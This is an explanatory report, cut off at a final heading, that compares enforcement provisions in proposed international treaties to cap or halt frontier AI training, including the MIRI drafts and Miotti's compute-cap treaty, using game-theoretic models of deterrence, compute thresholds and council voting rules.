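# Enforcement provisions in draft treaties to restrict frontier AI development

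## Why a limit on AI training needs enforcement

Since 2023 several groups of researchers and campaigners have published draft treaties that would cap, pause or centralise the training of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. All are still proposals. The enforcement provisions of such a treaty determine who monitors compliance, who may inspect, who rules on a breach, what penalties follow, and how members treat states that refuse to join or leave. One draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, which it defines as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. This report calls it the MIRI draft, after the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where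 Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work.

As with any treaty, no authority above states would enforce a treaty on AI. States often cooperate without one, as Oye noted in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (1985). Whether they would cooperate on a limit on AI training depends on what a state could gain by breaking the limit and what the others could do about it in time.

### What the limit measures

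A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it responds to an input. Engineers set the weights by running a program that repeatedly adjusts them, using a large body of data, until the model's outputs improve. This process, from start to finish, is called a training run. The largest models have hundreds of billions to trillions of weights, and training them takes thousands of specialised chips.

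The size of a training run is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it performs. Multiplying the number of chips, the useful operations each performs per second, and the length of the run gives a rough estimate. Scher and colleagues calculate that sixteen of NVIDIA's H100 chips, at half their rated speed, would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24 (which implies about 10^15 useful operations per chip per second). The MIRI draft requires approval and monitoring for runs between those two totals and bans larger ones. Other proposals set their main threshold between 10^21 and 10^25 FLOP.

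The drafters use FLOP, the number of calculations in training, as a proxy for what a model can do, because nobody can measure that before the model exists. Capability tends to rise with the amount of computation in training, a regularity that researchers call scaling laws. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review that ends with its own treaty proposal, therefore treats a FLOP threshold as an "initial filter" that picks out the models worth examining. The alternatives are harder to police. The number of weights also tracks capability, but outsiders can monitor it less easily, and no standard measure exists for the quality of training data. Computation is easier to monitor because it requires chips, which are physical goods from a handful of factories and can be counted.

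Training computation is only a proxy for capability. The scaling laws that link the two are empirical generalisations, and better algorithms let developers get more capability from the same computation every year. This matters for enforcement because breaking a fixed limit becomes more rewarding over time. Scholefield and colleagues report one suggestion that regulators revise thresholds every couple of months, and the MIRI draft pairs its FLOP limits with a ban on research into more efficient training. Critics also disagree about whether to count computation spent after the main training phase or while the model is in use.

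A government might exceed the limit because a more capable model could bring revenue, scientific results and military advantages. Such a model might also speed up AI research, in which case a small lead could grow into a large one within months or a few years. Restraint by one side alone achieves little. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A government may therefore cheat either to get ahead or because it fears that another country is about to do so.

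### Coordination, assurance and collaboration

Theorists of international cooperation have long separated these motives. In *Coordination and collaboration*, Stein (1982) classified agreements by what each state would do if left to itself, and he reprinted the analysis with slight changes in *Why Nations Cooperate* (1990). The tables below illustrate his categories. The first number in each cell is State A's ranking of the outcome and the second is State B's, with higher numbers better.

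In a coordination problem, the parties only need to agree on a common rule. For instance, two states that must exchange declarations about their chips need to use the same reporting format, but may not care which one.

| | B uses format 1 | B uses format 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses format 1** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A uses format 2** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Coordination agreements are self-enforcing, because once two states have settled on a common format, a state that switches hurts only itself. Stein's real-world example is the rule that air traffic controllers on international routes must be able to work in English. Bargaining is harder when each side favours a different standard, but even then a state that departs from the rule does so openly, to force a change, because it would gain nothing by departing in secret.

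An assurance problem looks like this:

| | B stays under the limit | B exceeds it |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays under the limit** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A exceeds it** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Both states like mutual restraint best, and neither wants to cheat a partner who complies. They can still both exceed the limit, because a state that distrusts the other will do so to avoid its worst outcome, being the only one to hold back. The parties need information about each other. Stein cites extradition treaties, which some governments require before they will hand over fugitives, even though the treaties give them little beyond confidence that the other side will reciprocate.

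A collaboration problem is the prisoners' dilemma:

| | B stays under the limit | B exceeds it |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays under the limit** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A exceeds it** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Here each state does better by exceeding the limit whatever the other does, so both exceed it and both get 2 when they could have had 3. This table differs from the assurance table only in that each state would rather be alone above the limit than have nobody above it. The difference matters greatly for a treaty because trust no longer helps. Even a state that is certain its partner will comply does better by exceeding the limit. Stein concluded that such agreements must define cheating explicitly and let each party detect it immediately. He pointed to SALT, the American and Soviet limits on nuclear missiles, as a case where compliance and policing were a constant concern.

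### When compliance pays

Because states deal with each other repeatedly, the prospect of later punishment can make restraint worthwhile even in a collaboration problem. Calculating how much punishment is needed, and how soon, requires replacing the rankings above with amounts. Suppose a state receives one of three monthly payoffs: *c* when all states comply, *t* when it cheats undetected, and *d* after the others have begun to punish it. Suppose also that it values next month's payoff at a fraction δ of this month's, that the others need *L* months to catch and punish it, and that punishment, once begun, never ends. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, describe such permanent punishment as the "grim strategy", the most extreme threat available in such a game.

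Permanent compliance is worth

c + δc + δ²c + … = c / (1 − δ).

Cheating is worth *t* for *L* months and *d* from then on:

t(1 − δ^L) / (1 − δ) + δ^L · d / (1 − δ).

Multiplying both by (1 − δ) and comparing them shows that compliance pays if c ≥ t − δ^L(t − d), which rearranges to

δ^L ≥ (t − c) / (t − d).

The right-hand side is the gain from cheating divided by what the cheater loses when punishment starts. With t = 5, c = 3, d = 1 and δ = 0.9, it is 2/4, or 0.5. Since 0.9^6 is 0.53, just above that threshold, and 0.9^7 is 0.48, just below it, the others can deter cheating if they catch and punish it within about six months, but not if they take seven.

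The six months are only as good as the numbers behind them, and some matter much more than others.

| Case | (t − c)/(t − d) | Longest lag that still deters |
|---|---|---|
| Base case | 0.50 | 6 months |
| Milder punishment (d = 2) | 0.67 | 3 months |
| Harsher punishment (d = −5) | 0.20 | 15 months |
| Bigger prize (t = 20) | 0.89 | 1 month |
| More patient state (δ = 0.99) | 0.50 | 68 months |

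A monthly δ of 0.9 is steep, since it means that a government values a payoff a year away at 28% of the same payoff today. That would be odd for a trade agreement, but δ also has to account for the chance that the game ends before the payoff arrives, because the treaty collapses or a breakthrough elsewhere makes it irrelevant. In AI that chance is plausibly high. Detection may also fail altogether. If the probability that the others ever catch the cheat is only *q*, the condition becomes qδ^L ≥ (t − c)/(t − d), and in the base case the others can't deter a state that expects to escape detection more than half the time, however quickly they respond.

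All of this assumes that punishment leaves the cheater worse off than compliance would have. If *d* equals *c*, the right-hand side is 1, and no lag is short enough because δ^L is always below 1. The same is true if *d* is larger than *c*, since the cheater then prefers even its punished state to mutual restraint. This could happen if the forbidden model gave its owner such an economic or military lead that sanctions no longer hurt, or that the others no longer dared to impose them. Deterrence would fail even if the cheater only expected such a lead. Stein had a related doubt about repeated games between states in general. Cooperation through repetition requires indefinite play, but states know that they can disappear, and the stakes are often too high for them to risk being exploited.

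Enforcement has to stop a prohibited training run before it produces a superintelligence. Scher and colleagues use "breakout time" for the interval between when a group starts trying to build a superintelligence and when it succeeds. Enforcers must detect the violation, decide to act and physically stop the work within that interval. A treaty can also lengthen the breakout time. The MIRI draft allows for a cap on chip production so that no party can stockpile chips before it withdraws. Its drafters also considered destroying existing chips, which would force a cheater to build a chip industry first, but decided that the extra time was not clearly worth the loss if inspectors can track the chips.

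### Which problem AI limits pose

How much enforcement a training limit needs depends partly on whether states would gain by cheating. Scher and colleagues think they would not. Their notes on Article X, which covers intelligence gathering and inspections, describe the "lose-lose nature" of a race to superintelligence and call the incentives to defect "illusory". If nobody can control a superintelligence, the state that builds one first loses along with everyone else. On that view, the assurance table is the right one, and monitoring matters mainly because it reassures states that others aren't racing.

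In the same report, however, they describe developers who are racing despite their own worries as "stuck in a collective action problem", which is closer to the collaboration table. The two descriptions are compatible if one concerns what companies and governments believe today and the other what they would believe once persuaded. The draft is meant for a world in which Washington and Beijing have already become very worried about superintelligence, but not everyone is that worried. Scher and colleagues reject several strategies, including Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 proposal to race ahead while slowing one's opponents, which makes sense only if there is a prize to win.

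The disagreement depends on how likely governments think a catastrophe is and how bad they think it would be. Suppose that, in a single play of the game, successful cheating is worth 5, mutual restraint 3 and a catastrophe −15. A state that puts the chance of catastrophe at *p* expects 5(1 − p) − 15p from cheating. That equals 3 when *p* is 10%, so a government that believes the risk is 2% is tempted to cheat and one that believes it is 20% is not. The −15 is arbitrary, and a worse catastrophe would remove the temptation at a lower probability. At −95, a 2% risk is enough. This favours the MIRI view more than one might expect, since governments can prefer restraint without being sure of disaster. The view fails for a government that thinks the risk is negligible, or one that trusts its own laboratory to control an AI that a rival's could not.

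Two parties to the same treaty may therefore face different incentives. Stein discussed this case too, and expected the agreement to restrict members who would otherwise cheat and give guarantees to those who only need reassurance. A drafter cannot easily tell which government is which, and governments change. It seems safer to treat the problem as one of collaboration, because monitoring and penalties designed for a state tempted to cheat will also reassure a frightened one, while reassurance alone will not restrain a state that is tempted. But intrusive inspection exposes secrets, and a penalty imposed on a false alarm could start the race that the treaty exists to prevent. The MIRI drafters call the incentives illusory, but they hedge by providing for sanctions and, as a last resort, force.

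### Is punishment what keeps treaties?

A long-running argument among scholars of international law and politics bears on the same choice. In work from the early 1990s, Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes held that states mostly keep their agreements, and that threats contribute little to this. They attributed breaches to ambiguous treaty language, governments that lack the capacity to do what they promised, and social or economic changes beyond anyone's control. Their remedies were clearer procedures for settling disputes, technical and financial help, and transparency. They argued that punishment is costly, falls mainly on weak states, and risks a chain of retaliation that does more harm than the original breach. Scholars who share this outlook form the managerial school. Downs, a critic of the school, sums up its position in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation* as the claim that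 formal enforcement provisions are "almost irrelevant".

Downs and colleagues accept that compliance with treaties is generally good but deny that this shows much, because states tend to sign treaties they can keep without much effort. They imagine a school board member who concludes that rehearsals are useless because orchestras that rehearse 75% less make no more mistakes than the rest. She overlooks that those orchestras chose easier pieces. A proper comparison of treaties has to control for what they call the depth of cooperation, the extent to which a treaty makes states depart from what they would have done without it.

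In their model of a tariff treaty, both states start with tariffs of 100%, and a 5% cut holds if each violation brings two periods of retaliation. Deeper cuts raise the gain from cheating faster than the gain from complying, so they need longer punishments, and even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%. Their historical evidence is consistent with this but not conclusive. SALT II, the second American-Soviet missile agreement, left room for the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70%. Most of the reductions in ozone-destroying chemicals came before states ratified the Montreal Protocol. States repeatedly cheated, sometimes secretly, on the warship sizes set by the ambitious naval treaty that the great powers concluded in Washington in the early 1920s. The United States missed most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics discouraged a response to those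 it knew about.

The agreements that removed intermediate-range missiles from Europe and cut strategic arsenals around the end of the Cold War were deep but had no real provision for punishment, which is awkward for Downs and colleagues as well. They reply that the Soviet collapse had changed what Moscow would have done even without the agreements, which may be right but is hard to test. They also concede that their argument "fizzles" if prisoners' dilemmas are rarer among treaties than game theorists suppose.

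A cap on AI training would require firms and governments to give up something they are doing and want to continue. The MIRI draft of November 2025 would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP, yet DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B had each already taken an estimated four or five times that much compute to train. If any treaty needs enforcement, one like this does. Some breaches would surely still be unintentional, as the managerial diagnosis suggests. Parties might dispute a count of FLOP, or a ministry might be unable to keep track of its own country's chips. A treaty needs a way to resolve such cases without treating them as attempts to build superintelligence.

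The two schools come closest to agreeing on transparency. Chayes and Chayes argued that the likelihood of discovery deters violations regardless of the prospect of sanctions, because a violation brings less benefit if others will expose it. Downs and colleagues answered with a question the strategist Fred Iklé had asked in 1961, "After detection, what?" Discovery reduces the violator's payoff only if somebody reacts to it.

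### Five questions for a draft

The inequality and the breakout deadline together suggest what to look for in any treaty text.

1. Who detects a violation? A monitor that depends on what the suspect declares will miss a hidden run, and a low chance of detection can defeat even a severe penalty.
2. Who decides that a violation has occurred? Evidence of a large run does nothing until some person or body has the authority to call it a breach.
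3. Who punishes, or stops the run? The penalty has to leave the cheater worse off than compliance, and those who would impose it must be willing to bear the cost.
4. How fast does all this happen? The clock runs from the first day of the forbidden run to the day the penalty bites or the chips stop, and a deadline for one step in between says little about the whole.
5. Can the accused block it? Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the main trade treaty after 1945, either party to a dispute could veto the panel's findings, and members used sanctions only once in its history. As Downs and colleagues recount, governments removed that veto when they created the World Trade Organization and took on deeper commitments.

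## The draft texts and how much of each is written as law

Those questions apply only to texts with clauses, and several of the best-known proposals have none. Some describe an institution or a series of policies and leave lawyers to draft the treaty. Others consist of numbered articles, though an article may contain only a promise to hold talks. Some drafts also share authors. Andrea Miotti contributed to three and Tolga Bilge to two, so an idea sometimes appears in more than one draft only because the same person worked on them.

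### Plans that describe a treaty

In October 2023 Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed the *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, an international laboratory with the sole right to develop the most advanced AI. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual work.) Member states would enforce a moratorium on everyone else, but systems built for narrow tasks would remain legal. Because any advanced training run outside the laboratory would be a breach, nobody would have to judge whether a particular run was safe. The paper argues for the institution without drafting it, and explicitly leaves aside the legal rules needed to enforce the ban.

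The idea of a joint project also appears in later texts. Scher and colleagues reject one as a way to avoid the race now, but they list a globally monitored development project among the possible conditions for lifting the restrictions they propose.

Bilge's *Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation*, also from 2023, is a blueprint that combines limits on training compute, lowered over time, with a joint laboratory for safety research. He and Miotti then wrote *A Narrow Path* (2024) with Dave Kasten and James Newport for the campaign group ControlAI. The first of its three phases, Phase 0, is meant to prevent the emergence of superintelligence, and the later phases cover international coordination and the eventual development of safe, transformative AI. According to *Local detours on a narrow path*, a critique that tests the plan against China's domestic politics, independent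 national agencies, corporate oversight and an international treaty would enforce Phase 0. The critic finds the logic clear but thinks the plan mostly sets aside political enforcement and incentives. This is one reader's view, but it fits a plan in which the treaty is one of several policy instruments.

Scholefield and colleagues propose the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which Barten had outlined in a 2024 TIME essay. Its members would agree on a compute threshold above which developers must submit to audits of their models, information security and governance. A network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced AI systems, would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risk became unacceptable. Unlike under MAGIC, large training runs could go ahead by default unless the auditors objected, so a developer would have less reason to hide a run that it expected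 to pass. The treaty depends heavily on whether the institutes can recognise a dangerous model and whether their governments would let them stop it.

Two other proposals are looser, and neither is a text that a government could sign. The Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, suggested a framework convention in 2024, under which states would first agree on general aims and leave detailed obligations to later protocols. The campaign group PauseAI asks for a treaty that would halt the training of general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, with 10^25 FLOP as one of its markers, and for an international agency to supervise the halt.

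### A treaty that postpones its own enforcement

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) contains a complete treaty of fourteen articles, which Miotti drafted with Akash Wasil. States would prohibit AI systems above a Moratorium Threshold, initially 10^24 FLOP, and regulate those above a Danger Threshold of 10^21 FLOP. Developers of systems between the two thresholds would have to show that they follow safeguards such as risk assessments and outside audits. A separate clause bans human-level AI and superintelligence regardless of how much compute they need.

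This draft has the most complete formal provisions of the texts. It has rules for signature, ratification and entry into force, names the UN Secretary-General as depositary, and makes six language versions equally authentic. It takes effect 60 days after the second ratification, so any two states could bring it into force between themselves, even if neither has trained a large model.

The obligations on developers are firm, but the enforcement articles mostly commit states to further talks, and no clause provides for sanctions. Each state would report the size and location of its large chip concentrations to "relevant international authorities", and states would negotiate in good faith to create an agency to verify compliance. Until those negotiations succeed, it is unclear which body would receive the reports. States also promise to negotiate a protocol that would let independent evaluators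 investigate within their borders. They must report suspected dangerous development to the UN Security Council, where the five permanent members hold vetoes.

Miotti borrowed from the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which limits the spread of nuclear weapons. The NPT shows the risk in this approach, because it committed its members to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament and the nuclear powers still have their arsenals. Its inspection provisions did much better, but the treaty could assign that work to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which had already existed for more than a decade. No AI treaty would have an existing agency like this to use.

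The moratorium, though a firm obligation, may also be too broad to enforce. It covers possession and use as well as development, and makes no exception for existing models. Scher and colleagues estimate that by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10^24 FLOP, many of them free to download. Inspectors could not recall all those copies. For such models, the MIRI draft therefore bans only substantial further training.

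### The versions of the MIRI text

The MIRI draft began as a treaty published in September 2025 alongside Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, each article comes with notes on the reasoning and on precedents from arms control. The drafters say that they are not well versed in international law, and MIRI presents the result as a preliminary sketch that may contain foolish mistakes. The revised text of November 2025 has fifteen articles and keeps this format. Article numbers are not a safe guide across versions, since Scher described one with sixteen articles in a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*

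Both versions use the same thresholds. Training runs above 10^22 FLOP must be declared, and those above 10^24 are banned. Both also add a limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training of existing models. States must gather every set of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s into monitored facilities. Both versions also limit research into more capable general AI and more efficient training. People could keep running existing models, and the supervising body could exempt work such as medical AI or self-driving cars, even above the 10^24 limit.

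Under the definitions in the MIRI draft, if a developer exceeds the limits without authorisation, the other parties may presume that it is trying to create a superintelligence. They don't have to prove what it intended or what the finished model could do. Miotti's ban on human-level AI has no such presumption, and governments could disagree for years about whether a given system is human-level. But the MIRI draft's definition of a training run does not settle whether successive runs on the same model count together, so a developer might claim that a series of runs just under 10^22 FLOP needs no approval.

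The largest change between the September and November drafts is in who does the monitoring. The September draft would have created an International Superintelligence Agency with a conference of all members, a fifteen-seat council and its own inspectors. The November draft has an Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, and a secretariat called the Coalition Technical Body (CTB), which receives declarations and coordinates monitoring by the parties. The two countries also verify compliance independently through their own intelligence services.

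MIRI had already acknowledged that governments might refuse to give an international organisation as much authority as the September design required, or might suspect that its strongest members controlled it. The November draft deals with this by openly giving control to the two strongest members, the United States and China. That is probably more realistic about those two countries, but it places greater demands on the others. The September agency would have kept information about declared runs to itself unless it found a violation, whereas the CTB in the November text withholds nothing from the United States and China. A French or Korean developer would in effect be showing its work to two foreign governments, and its own government would have no vote on the council.

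Several smaller changes suggest tighter control of training and somewhat lighter control of people. The September text let a declared training run go ahead if the agency did not respond within thirty days. The November text requires written approval from American and Chinese inspectors and allows only techniques on an approved list. The September text also suggested monitoring the whereabouts of researchers who had worked in restricted fields, while the November text mentions only their employment.

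The wording also changed from "Each Party to this Treaty shall not develop" superintelligence to "Each Party to this Agreement does not develop" it, and most other uses of "shall" disappeared. International law treats a written agreement between states as a treaty, whatever its title, if they intend it to bind them. But treaty drafters conventionally use "shall" to signal that intention, and governments avoid the word when they want a political commitment instead. A final text would have to make clear whether it is legally binding, because otherwise a state accused of a breach could easily argue that it is not.

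The November draft also has practical gaps that prevent governments from signing it as it stands. It has no article on signature, ratification or entry into force, although several deadlines run from the day it enters into force. It leaves important details to annexes that nobody has written, including the precise definition of an AI chip and the methods for monitoring chip factories. Scher and colleagues defend leaving these details for later by analogy with the NPT, whose members each settled the details of inspection with the IAEA afterwards. They also call their numbers best guesses. This is reasonable for a first draft, but many disputes about compliance would depend on these details.

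The publications that followed in 2026 restate the draft without rewriting it. The conference version by Scher and colleagues keeps the general argument and describes the treaty, but refers readers to the earlier paper for the articles. MIRI's *Summary*, from May 2026, goes through the fifteen articles informally.

### What the articles provide

The table compares the three texts that have treaty articles. "Clause" means the text contains an operative provision, and "promise" means it commits states only to negotiate one. The table omits MAGIC, *A Narrow Path* and the Conditional AI Safety Treaty because they contain descriptions rather than articles.

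| | Miotti (2023) | MIRI, September 2025 | MIRI draft, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Monitoring body** | Promise: states will negotiate an agency | Clause: new agency with its own inspectors | Clause: secretariat that coordinates monitoring by the parties |
| **Inspections of suspected sites** | Promise: states will negotiate a protocol | Clause: council approves by majority | Clause: council approves by consensus |
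| **Sanctions** | No provision | Clause: council may call for them | Clause: council may call for them |
| **Disputes** | Clause: negotiation or other peaceful means | Clause: council decides whether a breach occurred | Clause: council decides whether a breach occurred |
| **Withdrawal** | Clause: six months' notice | Clause | Clause: twelve months' notice, and chips removed or disabled |

A drafted clause can still be weak. Under both MIRI texts, the council can "call for" sanctions, but each member decides whether to impose them. Miotti's clause on disputes is fully drafted but gives nobody the power to rule on them. Still, negotiators can at least strengthen or reject a specific clause. If a treaty only promises to add a provision later, the hardest bargaining happens when the cap may already restrain the states that joined in good faith.

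### Why the thresholds differ

The thresholds range from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP or above, but the texts differ less than that range suggests because the thresholds trigger different requirements. Miotti's text requires safeguards from 10^21 FLOP, MIRI's requires approval from 10^22, and both ban training at 10^24.

The remaining difference is partly about how far below the scale of existing models to set the limit. MIRI cites an estimate that about 30 models had passed 10^25 FLOP as of 2025, the first of them GPT-4. A ban at 10^25 would therefore roughly rule out models much bigger than GPT-4, while a ban at 10^24 would forbid developers to repeat many things they have already done. Scher and colleagues chose the lower figure because nobody knows at what scale models become dangerous, and setting the limit too high could be disastrous.

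Better algorithms also loosen a fixed compute threshold, because they reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that this requirement falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a tenfold difference between two caps equals about 2.1 years of progress (log 10 / log 3). Miotti's treaty and the MIRI draft both ban training above 10^24 FLOP, but the MIRI draft appeared two years later, when the same compute would have achieved what previously took nine times as much. By this measure, its cap is much looser than Miotti's was when proposed. Both texts provide for revising the figure.

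Enforcement pulls in the other direction, because a lower cap is harder to police. Suppose that the cap is *C*, that each hidden chip performs *r* useful operations per second, and that a cheat is willing to wait *T* seconds. The number of hidden chips it needs is

N = C / (rT).

Sixteen H100s could reach a cap of 10^24 FLOP in two years, as calculated earlier, and the MIRI draft sets its limit on undeclared clusters at that size. Reaching a cap of 10^25 in the same time would take about 160. The difference matters because Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to find clusters of 10,000 chips fairly easily, are unsure about 1,000, and think the search may become quite difficult below 100. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, preventing the same capability would require inspectors to lower the limit from 16 chips to about five after one year and about two after two years, which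 is closer to a desktop computer than a data centre.

The lower thresholds have a similar drawback. Sixteen H100s would reach Miotti's Danger Threshold in about 17 hours, so regulators would have to oversee many small projects, including university ones, to catch the few that matter. Scher and colleagues set their monitoring threshold ten times higher, partly so that hobbyists would not cross it by accident.

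Even identical figures may not describe the same amount of training. Computers can store numbers with more or less precision, and less precise arithmetic is faster. Miotti defines FLOP as 32-bit operations, but developers now train large models mostly with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. A government could argue that such operations don't count, or count only after a conversion the treaty doesn't specify. The MIRI draft closes this loophole by counting either the total operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

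### What governments have adopted

No government has adopted any of these drafts, and existing instruments are much weaker. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024, is legally binding on states that ratify it. It concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and sets no limit on training. Parties report on their own compliance to a conference of the parties, set up their own domestic oversight, and settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means. The convention provides for no international inspections or penalties. It also excludes national defence and lets states exempt activities that protect their national security, the areas where a secret training programme would be most likely.

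On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Most company promises have not included an outside auditor, and an auditor with enough access might discover a dangerous project. But the accord is voluntary and binds no state. Trump called it morally binding, but no court can enforce it, so a company that ignored its auditor would face only embarrassment and political pressure.

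Four days earlier the United States had announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue with China, with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Beijing calls it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. Neither government accepted a limit on training, so there is nothing yet to inspect or punish. Miotti's treaty includes a hotline between leaders for similar purposes. MIRI sketches a path to adoption in which secure channels between American and Chinese officials come early, followed by notice of major training runs, joint tests of verification methods and finally a binding agreement.

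## Setting up the body that monitors and decides

A treaty that limits AI training needs a standing body to receive reports, approve inspections and change the limit as algorithms improve. The treaty's drafters must decide which states sit on the body, how they vote, what its officials may do without the members' approval, and who pays. These choices determine whether a powerful member could block an investigation of itself.

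### Which states sit on it

In the MIRI draft, the Executive Council at first consists of only the United States and China. It sets policy, adopts the budget, appoints the head of the CTB and approves challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspected sites. It may invite other members to join its discussions and see sensitive information, but they don't vote. Scher and colleagues don't specify which states might join the council later, and they expect governments to bargain for seats using whatever leverage they have.

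Taiwan has more leverage than almost any other government because it makes most of the world's AI chips, but Beijing is very unlikely to accept it as a member state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's position under the NPT. Taiwan is not a party to that treaty but considers itself bound by its principles, and admits nuclear inspectors under an agreement with the United States and the IAEA. A similar arrangement for AI would probably get inspectors into the chip factories, but Taiwan would have no say over the rules they applied.

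The September 2025 version, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spreads authority much more widely. Its International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA) has a Conference of the Parties in which every member has one vote. The Conference meets at least once a year, sets policy, adopts the budget and elects ten of the fifteen members of an Executive Council, with those seats divided by region. The permanent members of the UN Security Council hold the other five seats, but without vetoes.

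Under Miotti and Wasil's draft treaty, members have only a yearly conference in Geneva until they negotiate the creation of an agency. The conference reviews the thresholds but has no voting rule for changing them.

*A Narrow Path* waits until Phase 1 to set up its international institutions, which include a commission, a joint laboratory called GUARD and a judicial body. They are meant to keep the controls in place despite rivalry between states and secret AI development. This sequence lets a willing country start Phase 0 immediately under its own laws, but it leaves most of the enforcement to national regulators when governments have the least reason to trust each other.

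*A Narrow Path* also relies on companies. In an emergency, the authorities could call on a developer or its computing provider to shut a model down. A reader on the forum LessWrong objected that a firm might hesitate because the shutdown would cost it money. The reader proposed letting the regulator shut models down itself and letting firms sue if it did so needlessly.

### What happens when members disagree

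Under Article III of the MIRI draft, all "proactive" decisions of the Council need consensus, and each member can veto decisions of the CTB. These rules can help or hinder enforcement, depending on what happens when the two governments fail to agree.

| Decision in the MIRI draft | If the United States and China disagree |
|---|---|
| Start a training run above 10^22 FLOP | The run does not start |
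| Exempt a project, such as medical AI, from the limits | The limits apply |
| Pause an approved run that shows worrying capabilities | The run can continue |
| Keep an emergency change to the limits beyond thirty days | The old limits return |
| Inspect a suspected site | No inspection |
| Rule that a member has broken the agreement | No ruling |

In the first two rows, disagreement favours restraint. Because a declared run needs both countries' approval, either can stop the other's project before it begins. In the remaining rows, disagreement favours whoever wants to carry on. The CTB can order a pause if a model shows alarming capabilities during training, but on the wording of Article III the United States could veto a pause of an American run. The draft therefore controls declared projects tightly at the start but much less so afterwards. It protects least against a hidden project run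 by one of the two governments, the kind each will fear most.

Changes to the agreement follow a similar pattern. According to MIRI's summary of Article XIV, the CTB may update most definitions and methods unless a Council member vetoes the update, so these updates can pass without either government acting. Fundamental changes need an amendment that the whole Council supports. A review conference meets every three years. At the threefold yearly rate of algorithmic progress, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of 27 between conferences, so the routine updates matter far more than the conference.

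ISIA's Council would first seek consensus on matters of substance. If it had not reached consensus after 24 hours, a majority of the members present and voting would decide. A majority could also approve a challenge inspection, but appointing or recalling the head of the secretariat would need two thirds. Under these rules, the United States and China could both be outvoted.

The quorum is a weak point in that design. Ten members, two thirds of the Council, must attend, so any six could prevent a decision by staying away. A government that could not gather eight votes against an inspection might still persuade five other members to miss the meeting.

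### What the officials may do alone

The CTB's Director-General serves a four-year term, renewable once. If delay would pose a security risk, the Director-General may immediately change the FLOP thresholds, the size at which a group of chips counts as a covered cluster, or the boundaries of restricted research. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it.

Thirty days makes little difference to gradual progress, since an efficiency gain of threefold a year amounts to only about 9% in a month. The power is useful against sudden jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 7.2. After another jump of that size, keeping the same capability out of reach would require lowering the ban from 10^24 FLOP to about 1.4 × 10^23 and the limit on undeclared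 clusters from 16 H100s to about two. The Director-General could order both changes within a day, without waiting for two governments to study the evidence.

The new cluster limit, unlike the new training limit, could not take effect at once. The draft gives members 120 days after entry into force to find their clusters and move them into monitored facilities. Owners of small clusters could hardly move theirs in 30 days, and might not try if they expected the change to lapse.

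The wording also leaves unclear whether a Council member's general veto over the CTB applies during the thirty days. If it does, a government could cancel an emergency change on the day the Director-General made it. If it doesn't, the Director-General could reissue the same change on day 31, making a temporary power permanent. A final text should settle whether the veto applies and whether the Director-General can reissue an expired change. ISIA's Director-General would have the same thirty-day power, but a majority of the Council could extend a change even if the United States or China objected.

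### Staff and money

The CTB begins with seven divisions. Four do the main technical work of tracking chips and chip factories, verifying how owners use their chips, controlling research, and combining reports from members, intelligence services and whistleblowers. The other three handle technical reviews, administration and legal work. ISIA's secretariat has the same seven divisions, so the two versions differ more in who commands the staff than in what the staff do. In the CTB, representatives of every member state staff the research division, which maintains the list of restricted topics. This gives smaller countries some influence, though either Council member can veto the result.

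Both Council members must agree to appoint or recall the Director-General, so one government cannot dismiss a Director-General alone, but it can refuse a second term. A Director-General who wanted to stay would therefore have a reason to avoid offending either country. Either government can also refuse to fill the post, in which case nobody would hold the emergency power.

Council members fund the CTB's regular budget and decide how to split the cost. Ordinary members owe nothing, which should make joining easier for poorer countries, but this leaves the CTB dependent on two governments it may need to investigate. Either could block the budget or refuse to pay. Under the September version, every member contributes to ISIA's budget on a scale derived from that of the United Nations, where the United States and China together owe about two fifths of the regular budget. Losing either country's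 contribution would strain ISIA's finances but not bankrupt it. Neither version estimates the total cost.

### A laboratory that gains from the ban

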